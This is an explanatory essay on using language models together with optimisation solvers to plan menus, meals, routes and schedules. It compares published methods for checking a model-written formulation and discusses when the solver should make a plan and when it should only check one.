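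Gao and colleagues classify a failure as a copying error when the formulation has the right number of variables and constraints but the wrong optimal value. By that definition, copying errors made up 60–92% of the more capable language models' failures in that category. The definition is too broad, since a reversed inequality, or a variable allowed to take fractional values when it should be a whole number, would also count as a copying error.

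Their better evidence comes from an experiment that put the numbers in a file the code could read, so the language model didn't have to copy them. On 150 problems, accuracy rose from 83% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 38% to 65% for GPT-5-Nano. Removing the data also shortened the prompts, but padding them with irrelevant text made no significant difference to accuracy.

That experiment supplied a correct file. On another set of 100 problems, GPT-5-Nano's accuracy was 31% when it had to prepare the file itself, 47% when it wrote the code directly, and 78% when it was given a correct file. It sometimes left out whole fields, and in one type of error it recorded "90% confidence" as 90 instead of 0.9.

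Canteens are fairly well placed to avoid this problem. If a canteen already keeps its recipes, satisfaction scores and emissions figures in a spreadsheet, the manager can ask the model for code that reads the spreadsheet instead of typing the numbers into the request. The solver will then use the canteen's own figures, though these may still be poor estimates.

### Comparing a formulation with a correct one

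A proof of equivalence is the strictest test of a formulation. Zhu and Xu (2026), in *ModelEquivBench*, compare a generated formulation with a trusted reference and answer seven questions about the pair:

- Does the code run and produce a formulation that the checker can read?
- Can the checker match its variables to those of the reference?
- Do the two formulations allow the same plans?
- Do they still allow the same plans if one of them uses extra helper variables?
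- Do they rank plans in the same order?
- Do they have the same optimal value?
- Do they have the same optimal plans?

A formulation can pass some of these tests and fail others. Without the one-beef rule, the canteen formulation has the right optimal value, best plan and ranking, but it allows plans that break the rule. A formulation that minimises points instead of maximising them allows exactly the right plans but ranks them backwards.

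Zhu and Xu's program backs each conclusion with a certificate. To prove that two linear formulations allow the same plans, it shows that each constraint in one follows from a weighted combination of the constraints in the other. Suppose a language model adds an unrequested rule to the original canteen problem, limiting beef to two lunches. Subtracting the equation for ten lunches from the 26 kg cap gives

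$$(8B + 2C + L) - (B + C + L) \le 26 - 10, \quad \text{or} \quad 7B + C \le 16$$

Three beef lunches would make the left side at least 21, so the cap already rules them out and the extra rule changes nothing. A program that only compared the two lists of constraints would have marked the formulations as different. Zhu and Xu found that an existing structural test made this kind of error, rejecting 51 formulations that provably allowed the same plans as the reference.

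Three language models each attempted two versions of 173 problems, worded differently, for a total of 346 attempts per model. They had one try at each version and no chance to correct errors.

| Result | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code ran and gave a readable formulation | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Code ran, but the formulation was provably wrong in some respect | 49 | 35 | 25 |
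| Provably allowed the same plans as the reference | 108 | 41 | 84 |
| Provably had the same optimal value | 107 | 36 | 79 |

The first row is a poor guide to modelling skill, because the code also had to save the formulation in a particular file format. The second row is more informative. Of the formulations that ran, 13–22% were provably wrong, so code that runs without errors is weak evidence of a correct formulation. The true share may be higher, because even after matching the variables, the program could determine whether the two formulations allowed the same plans in only 35–53% of cases.

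Zhu and Xu found no case in which a formulation passed a strict comparison of optimal values but was wrong. Gao and colleagues had a similar result when they checked the formulations in one category that had passed their test. Software confirmed that 93% were equivalent to the reference, and they inspected the rest by hand and found only harmless rewriting.

These results suggest that a matching optimum misleads less often in practice than the canteen and aircraft examples might imply, but the risk remains. Gao and colleagues used random numbers with decimals, so almost any error that affects the optimum will change its value. An error in a constraint that doesn't affect the optimum will still go undetected, however random the numbers are. Zhu and Xu's count also leaves out errors that their program couldn't prove.

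None of these comparisons can be used for a new menu. Matching optimal values requires the right answer, counting constraints or proving equivalence requires a correct formulation, and the manager has neither. The comparisons are still useful for deciding which language model to trust with the job. A manager could also ask two language models for separate formulations and compare them. If the formulations are proven to differ, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, both could still have missed the same rule.

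### Testing with sample menus

Another approach is to test the formulation with plans already known either to obey every rule or to break exactly one. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) call this constraint injection in *Beyond Objective Equivalence*. If the formulation rejects a plan that obeys every rule, it contains a constraint that shouldn't be there. If it accepts a plan that breaks one rule, that rule is missing or misstated in the formulation.

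The sample plan would be a good test of the one-beef rule. It obeys every other rule, so a formulation that accepts it must lack the limit on beef. A plan meant to test a number in a rule should break that rule only slightly. In the original canteen problem, without the beef rule, a plan with 40 kg of emissions can't show whether the cap is the correct 26 kg or a mistaken 30 kg, because it exceeds both. Two beef, three chicken and five lentil lunches cause 27 kg, which exceeds only the correct cap.

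Luo and colleagues used these tests to select examples and reward correct answers when training VRPCoder, a small language model that writes solver code for delivery routes. It solved 93% of a benchmark covering 21 types of routing problem, 28 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike Sonnet, VRPCoder specialises in routing, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the tests contributed.

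A manager can use this method without a reference formulation, but somebody has to know whether each test plan is acceptable. For menus, the manager can write one acceptable menu and, for each rule, one that breaks it, without doing any mathematics. The tests will cover only the rules the manager remembers.

### Asking simpler questions

*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) automates the test plans by having a solver create them and a language model judge them. The language model first writes up to ten formulations of the same request. For each constraint in a formulation, the solver looks for three plans: one that satisfies it with room to spare, one exactly at the limit and one that breaks it. The language model then reads the original request and decides whether each plan is allowed. If its answers disagree with the formulation, the formulation gets a lower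 score.

In one example, a timber company can store up to 200,000 units, but the formulation mistakenly divides this by 10,000 and allows only 20. The solver produces plans with stocks of 19, 20 and 21 units. Under the formulation, 21 is too many, but the language model can easily infer from the description that all three are allowed, which exposes the mistake.

A second set of questions tests the objective. After the solver finds the best plan, the method hides one value and prompts the language model to calculate it from the rest. The faulty timber formulation also charged several times for storing the same stock. Given the purchases, sales and stock levels, the language model charged for storage once and got a different total profit. Calculating one missing value is much easier than solving the whole problem, which language models often fail to do unaided. The method then selects the formulation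 that agrees most with the language model's answers. Abdul Rahman and colleagues report that this improved accuracy on four benchmarks, and that strong agreement was a reliable sign that a formulation was correct.

The method needs no reference formulation, so a canteen could use it for a new menu. But it builds its questions from the constraints already in the formulation, so it can detect a missing rule only if one of the solver's plans happens to break it. Suppose the one-beef rule is missing again, and the solver picks the highest-scoring plan each time. To test the 26 kg cap, it might propose one beef, eight chicken and one lentil lunch at 25 kg, one beef and nine chicken at 26 kg, and ten beef lunches at 80 kg. The first two plans obey the missing rule and the third breaks both that rule and the cap, so the language model's answers would agree with the formulation every time. A manager's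 own test menu with two beef lunches, within the cap, would reveal the error.

The same language model writes the formulation and answers the questions, so if it misunderstands what the manager meant by "a portion", it may make the same mistake in both. Having a different model answer the questions would reduce this risk, but some requests are ambiguous enough to mislead both models.

None of these methods can find a rule that the manager never mentioned. Dantzig's nutritional requirements had no salt limit, so a formulation without one matched them. He discovered the omission by tasting the result, and Anne objected to the bran because she could picture him eating it. A canteen cook can catch similar problems by reading the solver's menu before serving it, and would surely question 16 units of a single food. But the cook would have no reason to question a menu based on an error as small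 as GPT-5's stray 3.16.

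## When should the solver make the plan instead of checking it?

Suppose the canteen's formulation contains no mistakes, and the manager uses it to check the sample plan. The solver finds that the plan's 68 points are 4 short of the best possible under the 26 kg cap, and the proof includes another menu of one beef and nine chicken lunches. The manager can serve that menu, so the language model's plan is redundant unless it has some merit that the scores and emissions figures leave out.

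### Proving that a plan is beatable

The same thing happens with most formulations, because the standard way to prove that a feasible plan isn't optimal is to find a better one. A ceiling above the plan's score doesn't prove that a better plan exists. Under the 30 kg cap, a 72-point plan was optimal even though the first ceiling was 73.

A checker may find a better plan that isn't the best one, but the manager can check that plan too and repeat this until the checker finds no improvement. Starting from the sample plan's 68 points, this takes at most four improvements, since each adds at least a point. If the scores had many digits, the improvements could be tiny and the process very long. Schulz, Weismantel and Ziegler (1995), in *0/1–Integer Programming*, prove that a shortcut exists for problems made up of yes-or-no choices. Menus fit this form because a planner can express "up to ten chicken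 lunches" as ten such choices.

The method first uses only the leading binary digit of each score, then the first two digits, and so on. Each round starts from the best plan of the round before. Adding a digit can leave that plan at most one point per choice below the new best plan. Each improvement gains at least one point, so a round needs at most one improvement per choice. A canteen with 200 yes-or-no choices and scores up to 1,000 (ten binary digits) would need ten rounds of at most 200 improvements, or 2,000 in total.

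Checking whether a plan is optimal is no easier than finding the best plan, if the checker has to work for any set of scores. *On the relative complexity of 15 problems related to 0/1-integer programming* lists both among problems that are about equally hard.

The argument doesn't apply when the solver's user only wants to check that a plan stays within the limits, which takes a few sums and doesn't produce an alternative menu. The argument is also weaker for very large problems, where the solver may run out of time. A language model's plan might then be better than anything the solver has found, and many solvers can use it as a starting point.

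### Dishes missing from the formulation

A language model can also suggest an option that the solver wasn't given. Suppose it replaces the six lentil lunches in the sample plan with a mushroom stew that isn't on the canteen's list. If diners would give the stew 7 points and it causes 1 kg of emissions, the new plan scores 74 points, above the certified maximum of 72, and causes 26 kg of emissions. The certificate is still correct, but it covers only menus of beef, chicken and lentils.

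In the certificate, each lunch slot is worth 19/3 points and each kilogram of emissions is worth 1/3 of a point. A new dish can raise the best total only if it earns more points than the slot and emissions it uses are worth. The stew earns 7 points and uses 6⅔ points' worth, so it might raise the total. The fish dish that a supplier offered earlier earns 6.75 points and emits 1.5 kg, so it uses about 6.83 points' worth, and no menu that adds only this fish to the original three dishes can beat 72. The test takes one comparison per dish, so a language model could suggest hundreds of dishes, and the solver would have to run again only if one of them passed.

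With the stew on the list, the solver finds a menu of two beef and eight stew lunches, which also earns 74 points but causes only 24 kg of emissions. The language model's menu is redundant again, though the solver needed the model's stew to find this one. The best menu in the Stanford study came from a similar division of work, in which a language model invented dishes and a solver chose among them.

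The weak point is the stew's score of 7, because nobody at the canteen has eaten it. If diners would really give it 6.5, the stew couldn't improve on the original menu.

Descriptions work differently, because they can make a dish already on the list sound more or less appealing to diners. The solver can account for this only if somebody measures the dish's score with the description attached. Cultural fit can partly be written as rules, such as excluding pork or serving fish on Fridays, and once the manager adds these to the formulation, the solver can follow them as well as a language model can. A language model's complete menu is most likely to be worth keeping when it suits the diners in ways that nobody has written down.

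### Calorie targets and palatable meals

*Agentic Numeric Optimization for Nutrition Planning* (2026) separates what the optimiser contributes from what the language model contributes by testing three meal planners on synthetic user profiles. In the hybrid planner, a language model reads a free-text request, calculates dietary targets, looks up suitable ingredients and writes a specification, and an optimiser then sets the quantities. The second planner has the same tools for targets and ingredients but no optimiser, so its language model adjusts the quantities by reasoning and checks the totals with a nutrient calculator. The third planner has no language model and uses fixed templates and simple rules to prepare the input for the same optimiser.

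One set of profiles used Canadian dietary reference intakes, and the other used targets in the style of the MyFitnessPal app.

| Result | Targets | Language model with calculator | Language model with optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 kcal of the target | Canadian | 9.0% | 79.5% |
| Within 10 kcal of the target | MyFitnessPal style | 3.1% | 78.0% |
| More than about 100 kcal off | Canadian | 74.8% | 6.8% |
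| More than about 100 kcal off | MyFitnessPal style | 79.7% | 6.8% |

A 10 kcal miss is 0.5% of a 2,000 kcal diet, less than the likely error in weighing food at home. But a planner that misses by more than 100 kcal three times out of four isn't much use to somebody counting calories. The language model couldn't find quantities that fitted even when the calculator showed how far off its plan was.

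The planner without a language model did numerically better than the hybrid in several calorie-error ranges. The accuracy therefore comes from the optimiser. For a user who only wants to hit a calorie target, the language model seems to add little beyond a convenient way to make the request.

Palatability gave the opposite result: the language model working without an optimiser did better than the hybrid. We would expect this from the redundancy argument if the formulation covered nutrients but not taste. A solver free to choose any quantity may pick an amount that suits the target but spoils the dish, like the 250 g of broccoli in Aguilera Moreno's optimal meal. The result doesn't prove that accurate meals must be less palatable. A cook could set a sensible range for each ingredient, and the solver could find the closest match to the target within those ranges.

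### Repairing a plan without a solver

Some planners check a language model's plans with exact arithmetic but leave all the improvements to the model. *ShanLiangRen* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which people can use through the Chinese app WeChat. The system draws on about 1.55 million recipes and 64,000 ingredients, each with figures for 64 nutrients.

GPT-5.4 first turns the user's request into rules, such as foods to avoid and the number of dishes per meal. A search program removes every ingredient and recipe that breaks them. GPT-5.4 then writes several plans for the day from what is left, with a portion size for each item. An ordinary program adds up the nutrients and reports which are too low or too high, and GPT-5.4 makes small changes to fix them. This repeats until the plans stop improving or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

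The program measures each miss against a recommended range. If a plan supplies an amount $n$ of a nutrient, and the range runs from $a$ to $b$, the deviation $d$ is:

$$d = \begin{cases} (a - n)/(b - a) & \text{if } n < a \\ 0 & \text{if } a \le n \le b \\ (n - b)/(b - a) & \text{if } n > b \end{cases}$$

If the range for protein is 60 to 80 g, a plan with 70 g has a deviation of zero. A plan with 50 g is 10 g short, which is half the width of the range, so its deviation is 0.5. The stated goal is to minimise a weighted sum of these deviations without breaking any of the user's rules.

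Xie and colleagues compared the system with three language models that received the same 300 requests and planned without it. A nutrition specialist checked all the plans by hand.

| Planner | Users' rules met | Nutrient targets met | Average deviation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 87.5% | 60.4% | 0.17 | 46 seconds |
| Doubao-seed 2.0 alone | 87.5% | 61.1% | 0.18 | 27 seconds |
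| Gemini-3 alone | 75.0% | 55.2% | 0.25 | 19 seconds |
| ShanLiangRen | 100.0% | 78.9% | 0.09 | 61 seconds |

The perfect score for users' rules probably owes a lot to the search program, because GPT-5.4 can't put peanuts in a plan if they aren't among the foods it can choose from. All four figures in that column are multiples of one eighth, which would be an odd coincidence across hundreds of separate requests. They may instead reflect a score for eight types of rule, which would make them less precise than they look.

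The increase in nutrient targets met, from 60.4% to 78.9%, is more informative, although the comparison doesn't separate the effects of better ingredient data and the repairs. It also doesn't show whether the other 21.1% of targets could have been met. The system keeps only plans that no other plan in its pool dominates, but the pool contains only the few plans that GPT-5.4 wrote. This is a much easier test to pass than Benson's, which considers every feasible plan.

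An optimiser could answer the question, at least for the dishes in a given plan. If the dishes stay the same and only the portions change, the nutrient totals are linear, and three linear conditions can replace the three cases in the formula:

$$d \ge \frac{a - n}{b - a}, \qquad d \ge \frac{n - b}{b - a}, \qquad d \ge 0$$

Minimising the weighted sum pushes each nutrient's $d$ down to the largest of the three values, so this is an ordinary linear program. A minimum of zero would mean that new portions could meet every target. If the minimum were higher, somebody would have to change a dish or relax a target, because changing the portions wouldn't be enough. The planner would also need to limit each portion so that the solver doesn't fix an iron shortage with a kilogram of spinach.

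The extra computation would be small. Aguilera Moreno solved typical meals in under a tenth of a second, even with whole servings, which make the problem harder. He also cites a study of infant feeding in which the available foods could supply only 63% of the recommended iron. A language model repairing a diet made from those foods would keep making changes until the system stopped it, and its users wouldn't know that the iron target was impossible to meet.

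### Giving the solver people's preferences

If the solver makes the plan, the language model can still help people turn what they want into numbers, which is the step most people find hardest. Systems that work this way differ in how much control the language model has over the formulation.

*LAPPI*, the software that picks recipe ingredients from a photo of a refrigerator, gives the language model little control. Its designers write the formulation in advance, and the model fills in the numbers. Their main test was planning city trips. A user describes the sights they enjoy, GPT-4 suggests places, and the user picks some of them. GPT-4 then scores each place from 0 to 10 and estimates how long a visit takes. Google Maps supplies the walking times, the user sets a limit for the whole trip, and the Gurobi solver chooses the route.

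Twelve people planned trips to cities they had never visited, with 20 minutes for each trip. Each person used two versions of LAPPI and a mix of Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT. All 24 LAPPI trips stayed within the time limit, compared with 8 of the 12 planned with the other tools. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same places, scores and times and asked it for routes. Its routes stayed within the limit in 23 of 24 cases but earned an average of 28 points, compared with about 38 for the solver's.

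People found LAPPI easier and more efficient than ordinary tools and had more confidence in its plans. However, their ratings of how well the finished trips reflected their preferences did not differ significantly between the two. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit, but it is still better evidence that a solver keeps a plan within its limits than that it makes a plan people like more. The extra 10 points come from scores that GPT-4 assigned, so they are an improvement only if those scores were right.

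The fixed formulation also restricts what people can ask for. The designers note that a request for an early lunch adds a timing rule, which LAPPI cannot represent.

### Reading priorities from a request

*LLMAP* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) plans routes for errands and sightseeing, and lets a language model set the weights between objectives. The language model reads a request and extracts the types of place to visit, any deadline, any required order, and two weights for how much the user cares about highly rated places and about short distances. A search program then tries the possible orders of visits and looks for the best route in each.

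The tests used 1,000 requests set in 27 cities. When the small language model Gemma-2-9B planned routes by itself, it completed 53% of the errands, and 22% of its routes included a visit outside opening hours. When it only read the requests and the search program planned the routes, the system completed 94% of the errands, with no visits outside opening hours. The routes were also about 45% shorter. Yuan and colleagues tried only small language models as unaided planners, so the gap might be narrower for a stronger model.

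The search program works from the language model's interpretation of the request. Gemma-2-9B got about 7% of the deadlines wrong, and the system's routes overran by an average of 15 minutes. The search is also inexact, because if the best route for a given order of visits breaks a limit, the program discards that order without trying the second-best route.

Weights were harder to infer than facts. GPT-4o scored at least 98% for places, deadlines and required order, but 89% for weights. Language models could tell whether a user cared a little, moderately or a lot about distance, but not much more precisely than that. Requests based on weights anywhere between 0.7 and 1 produced similar estimates, which is understandable because "I'm in a hurry" doesn't correspond to any particular number.

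Rough weights could cause trouble in the canteen, where a tiny change in the weight can switch the whole menu from chicken to beef. It would be safer for the language model to ask the manager for an emissions cap. Language models are good at reading numbers that people state outright, and a small error in a cap usually changes the menu less than a small error in a weight near a switching point.

### Letting the language model write the rules

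A language model that writes the whole formulation can handle requests its designers didn't foresee. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) tested this using maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), which describes a problem as a set of true-or-false conditions. The solver must meet every hard condition and minimise the total weight of the soft conditions it breaks. A canteen could make "no nuts" a hard condition and give "fish on Friday" a weight of 3 and "no soup on Monday" a weight of 1. If the solver had to break one of these two preferences, it would break the one about soup.

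In the method that worked better for the strongest language models, the model lists the variables, rules and preferences, then writes code that passes them to an exact solver. If the code doesn't run, the model is given the error message and tries again, up to five times. Orvalho and colleagues accepted a plan only if it obeyed every rule and had the lowest possible penalty under their own correct formulation. They used 75 problems, each in one version without preferences and three with them. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5.

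| Type of problem | Direct answers, all versions | With solver, all versions | With solver, no preferences | With solver, three versions with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group of unconnected points | 0% | 51% | 96% | 72%, 28%, 8% |
| Scheduling | 0% | 56% | 92% | 92%, 20%, 20% |
| Cheapest collection of sets that covers a list | 29% | 82% | 100% | 88%, 72%, 68% |

The scores of zero for direct answers are surprising, because the older GPT-5.1 found the best answer 91% of the time without a solver on the small problems in the NLCO benchmark. Differences in the prompts or the required answer format may account for some of the failures.

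The last two columns are more relevant to menus. GPT-5.5 nearly always stated the rules correctly but often got the preferences wrong. The solver would have returned the best plan for whatever problem the code encoded, which means many of these failures came with a valid proof of optimality for the wrong formulation.

One of the worked examples shows how a preference can get lost. The request is to schedule six jobs and, if several schedules miss the same deadlines, choose the earliest. Orvalho and colleagues present the schedule from GPT-5.5's code as optimal, and it has the lowest possible penalty. But it leaves the first time slot empty, and every job could start one slot earlier without missing another deadline.

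### Conversations about the plan

A designer can give the language model a short list of permitted changes, which allows more flexibility than a fixed formulation but less than free-form code. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin did this in *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) for a problem based on school start times in San Francisco. Ten schools each need one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. The language model can fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weight on an objective, cap an objective, or remove an earlier change. In a canteen, the equivalents would be requiring or banning a dish, changing the weight on emissions, and setting a cap.

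Drossman and colleagues tested the design on 436 simulated parents, principals and officials. A language model played each one, with private preferences that it expressed in everyday language. The assistant with the short list of changes led 65.1% of them to the best possible schedule for their preferences. An assistant that had the same background information but wrote its own code did so for 54.8%, and a general-purpose chatbot for 31.4%.

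The conversation mattered even more than the design. When the best assistant had to answer after a single message, it succeeded 16.7% of the time. This rose only to 26.3% when the simulated people were told to say everything relevant at the start. They often mentioned a concern only after seeing a schedule that made it worse.

Real people may be harder to satisfy than the simulated ones, who could look up whether a schedule was the best possible for them. Half of the simulated people could also see which of their wishes it met. The success rate was 44% among those who spoke vaguely and could see only whether a schedule was the best.

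There is good evidence that people discover their preferences as they go. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports this among people using a meeting scheduler that combined a language model with a solver. Its example is someone who realises they want a 15-minute break only after seeing more than two hours of meetings in a row. Similarly, a canteen manager might accept a 20 kg cap, see ten chicken lunches on the menu, and only then think of limiting repetition. Adding that rule and solving the problem again takes seconds.

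A solver can also give people a choice of plans. According to Drossman and colleagues, Boston's attempt to reorganise school times with an optimiser failed because the people affected felt excluded. In San Francisco, researchers built tools that let people explore the trade-offs and settle on a schedule themselves. A similar approach could help the canteen manager who wants satisfying lunches and low emissions but has no emissions cap in mind. A short list of Pareto-optimal menus would show how much emissions rise with each extra point of satisfaction, and the manager could choose among them with the diners.

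### Choosing a role for the solver

Whether the solver should make the plan or check it depends mainly on how much of what people want is in the formulation, and on whether they have agreed how to trade one goal against another. The answer may differ for parts of the same menu. A canteen could let the solver choose the weekday lunches while a cook and a language model plan a festival meal, which is then checked for allergens and cost.

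| Situation | Role for the solver | Work for people and the language model |
|---|---|---|
| The formulation covers everything important, the figures are good enough to separate the plans, and the manager has set a cap, weights or priorities | Decides the plan | The language model suggests dishes and helps to state the rules; a cook reads the menu before serving it |
| There are firm limits, such as allergens, cost or emissions, but quality depends on taste, custom or wording that nobody can score | Checks the limits only; if a plan fails, finds out whether any plan could pass | The language model writes and repairs the plan; people judge its quality |
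| The figures are good, but the manager has no cap in mind or different groups want different things | Offers a Pareto front | People choose a plan; the language model explains the differences and records new requests |
| There are no firm limits, and the scores are missing or too uncertain to tell one plan from another | No useful role yet | The language model suggests a few menus; diners try them, and their ratings can supply scores for next time |
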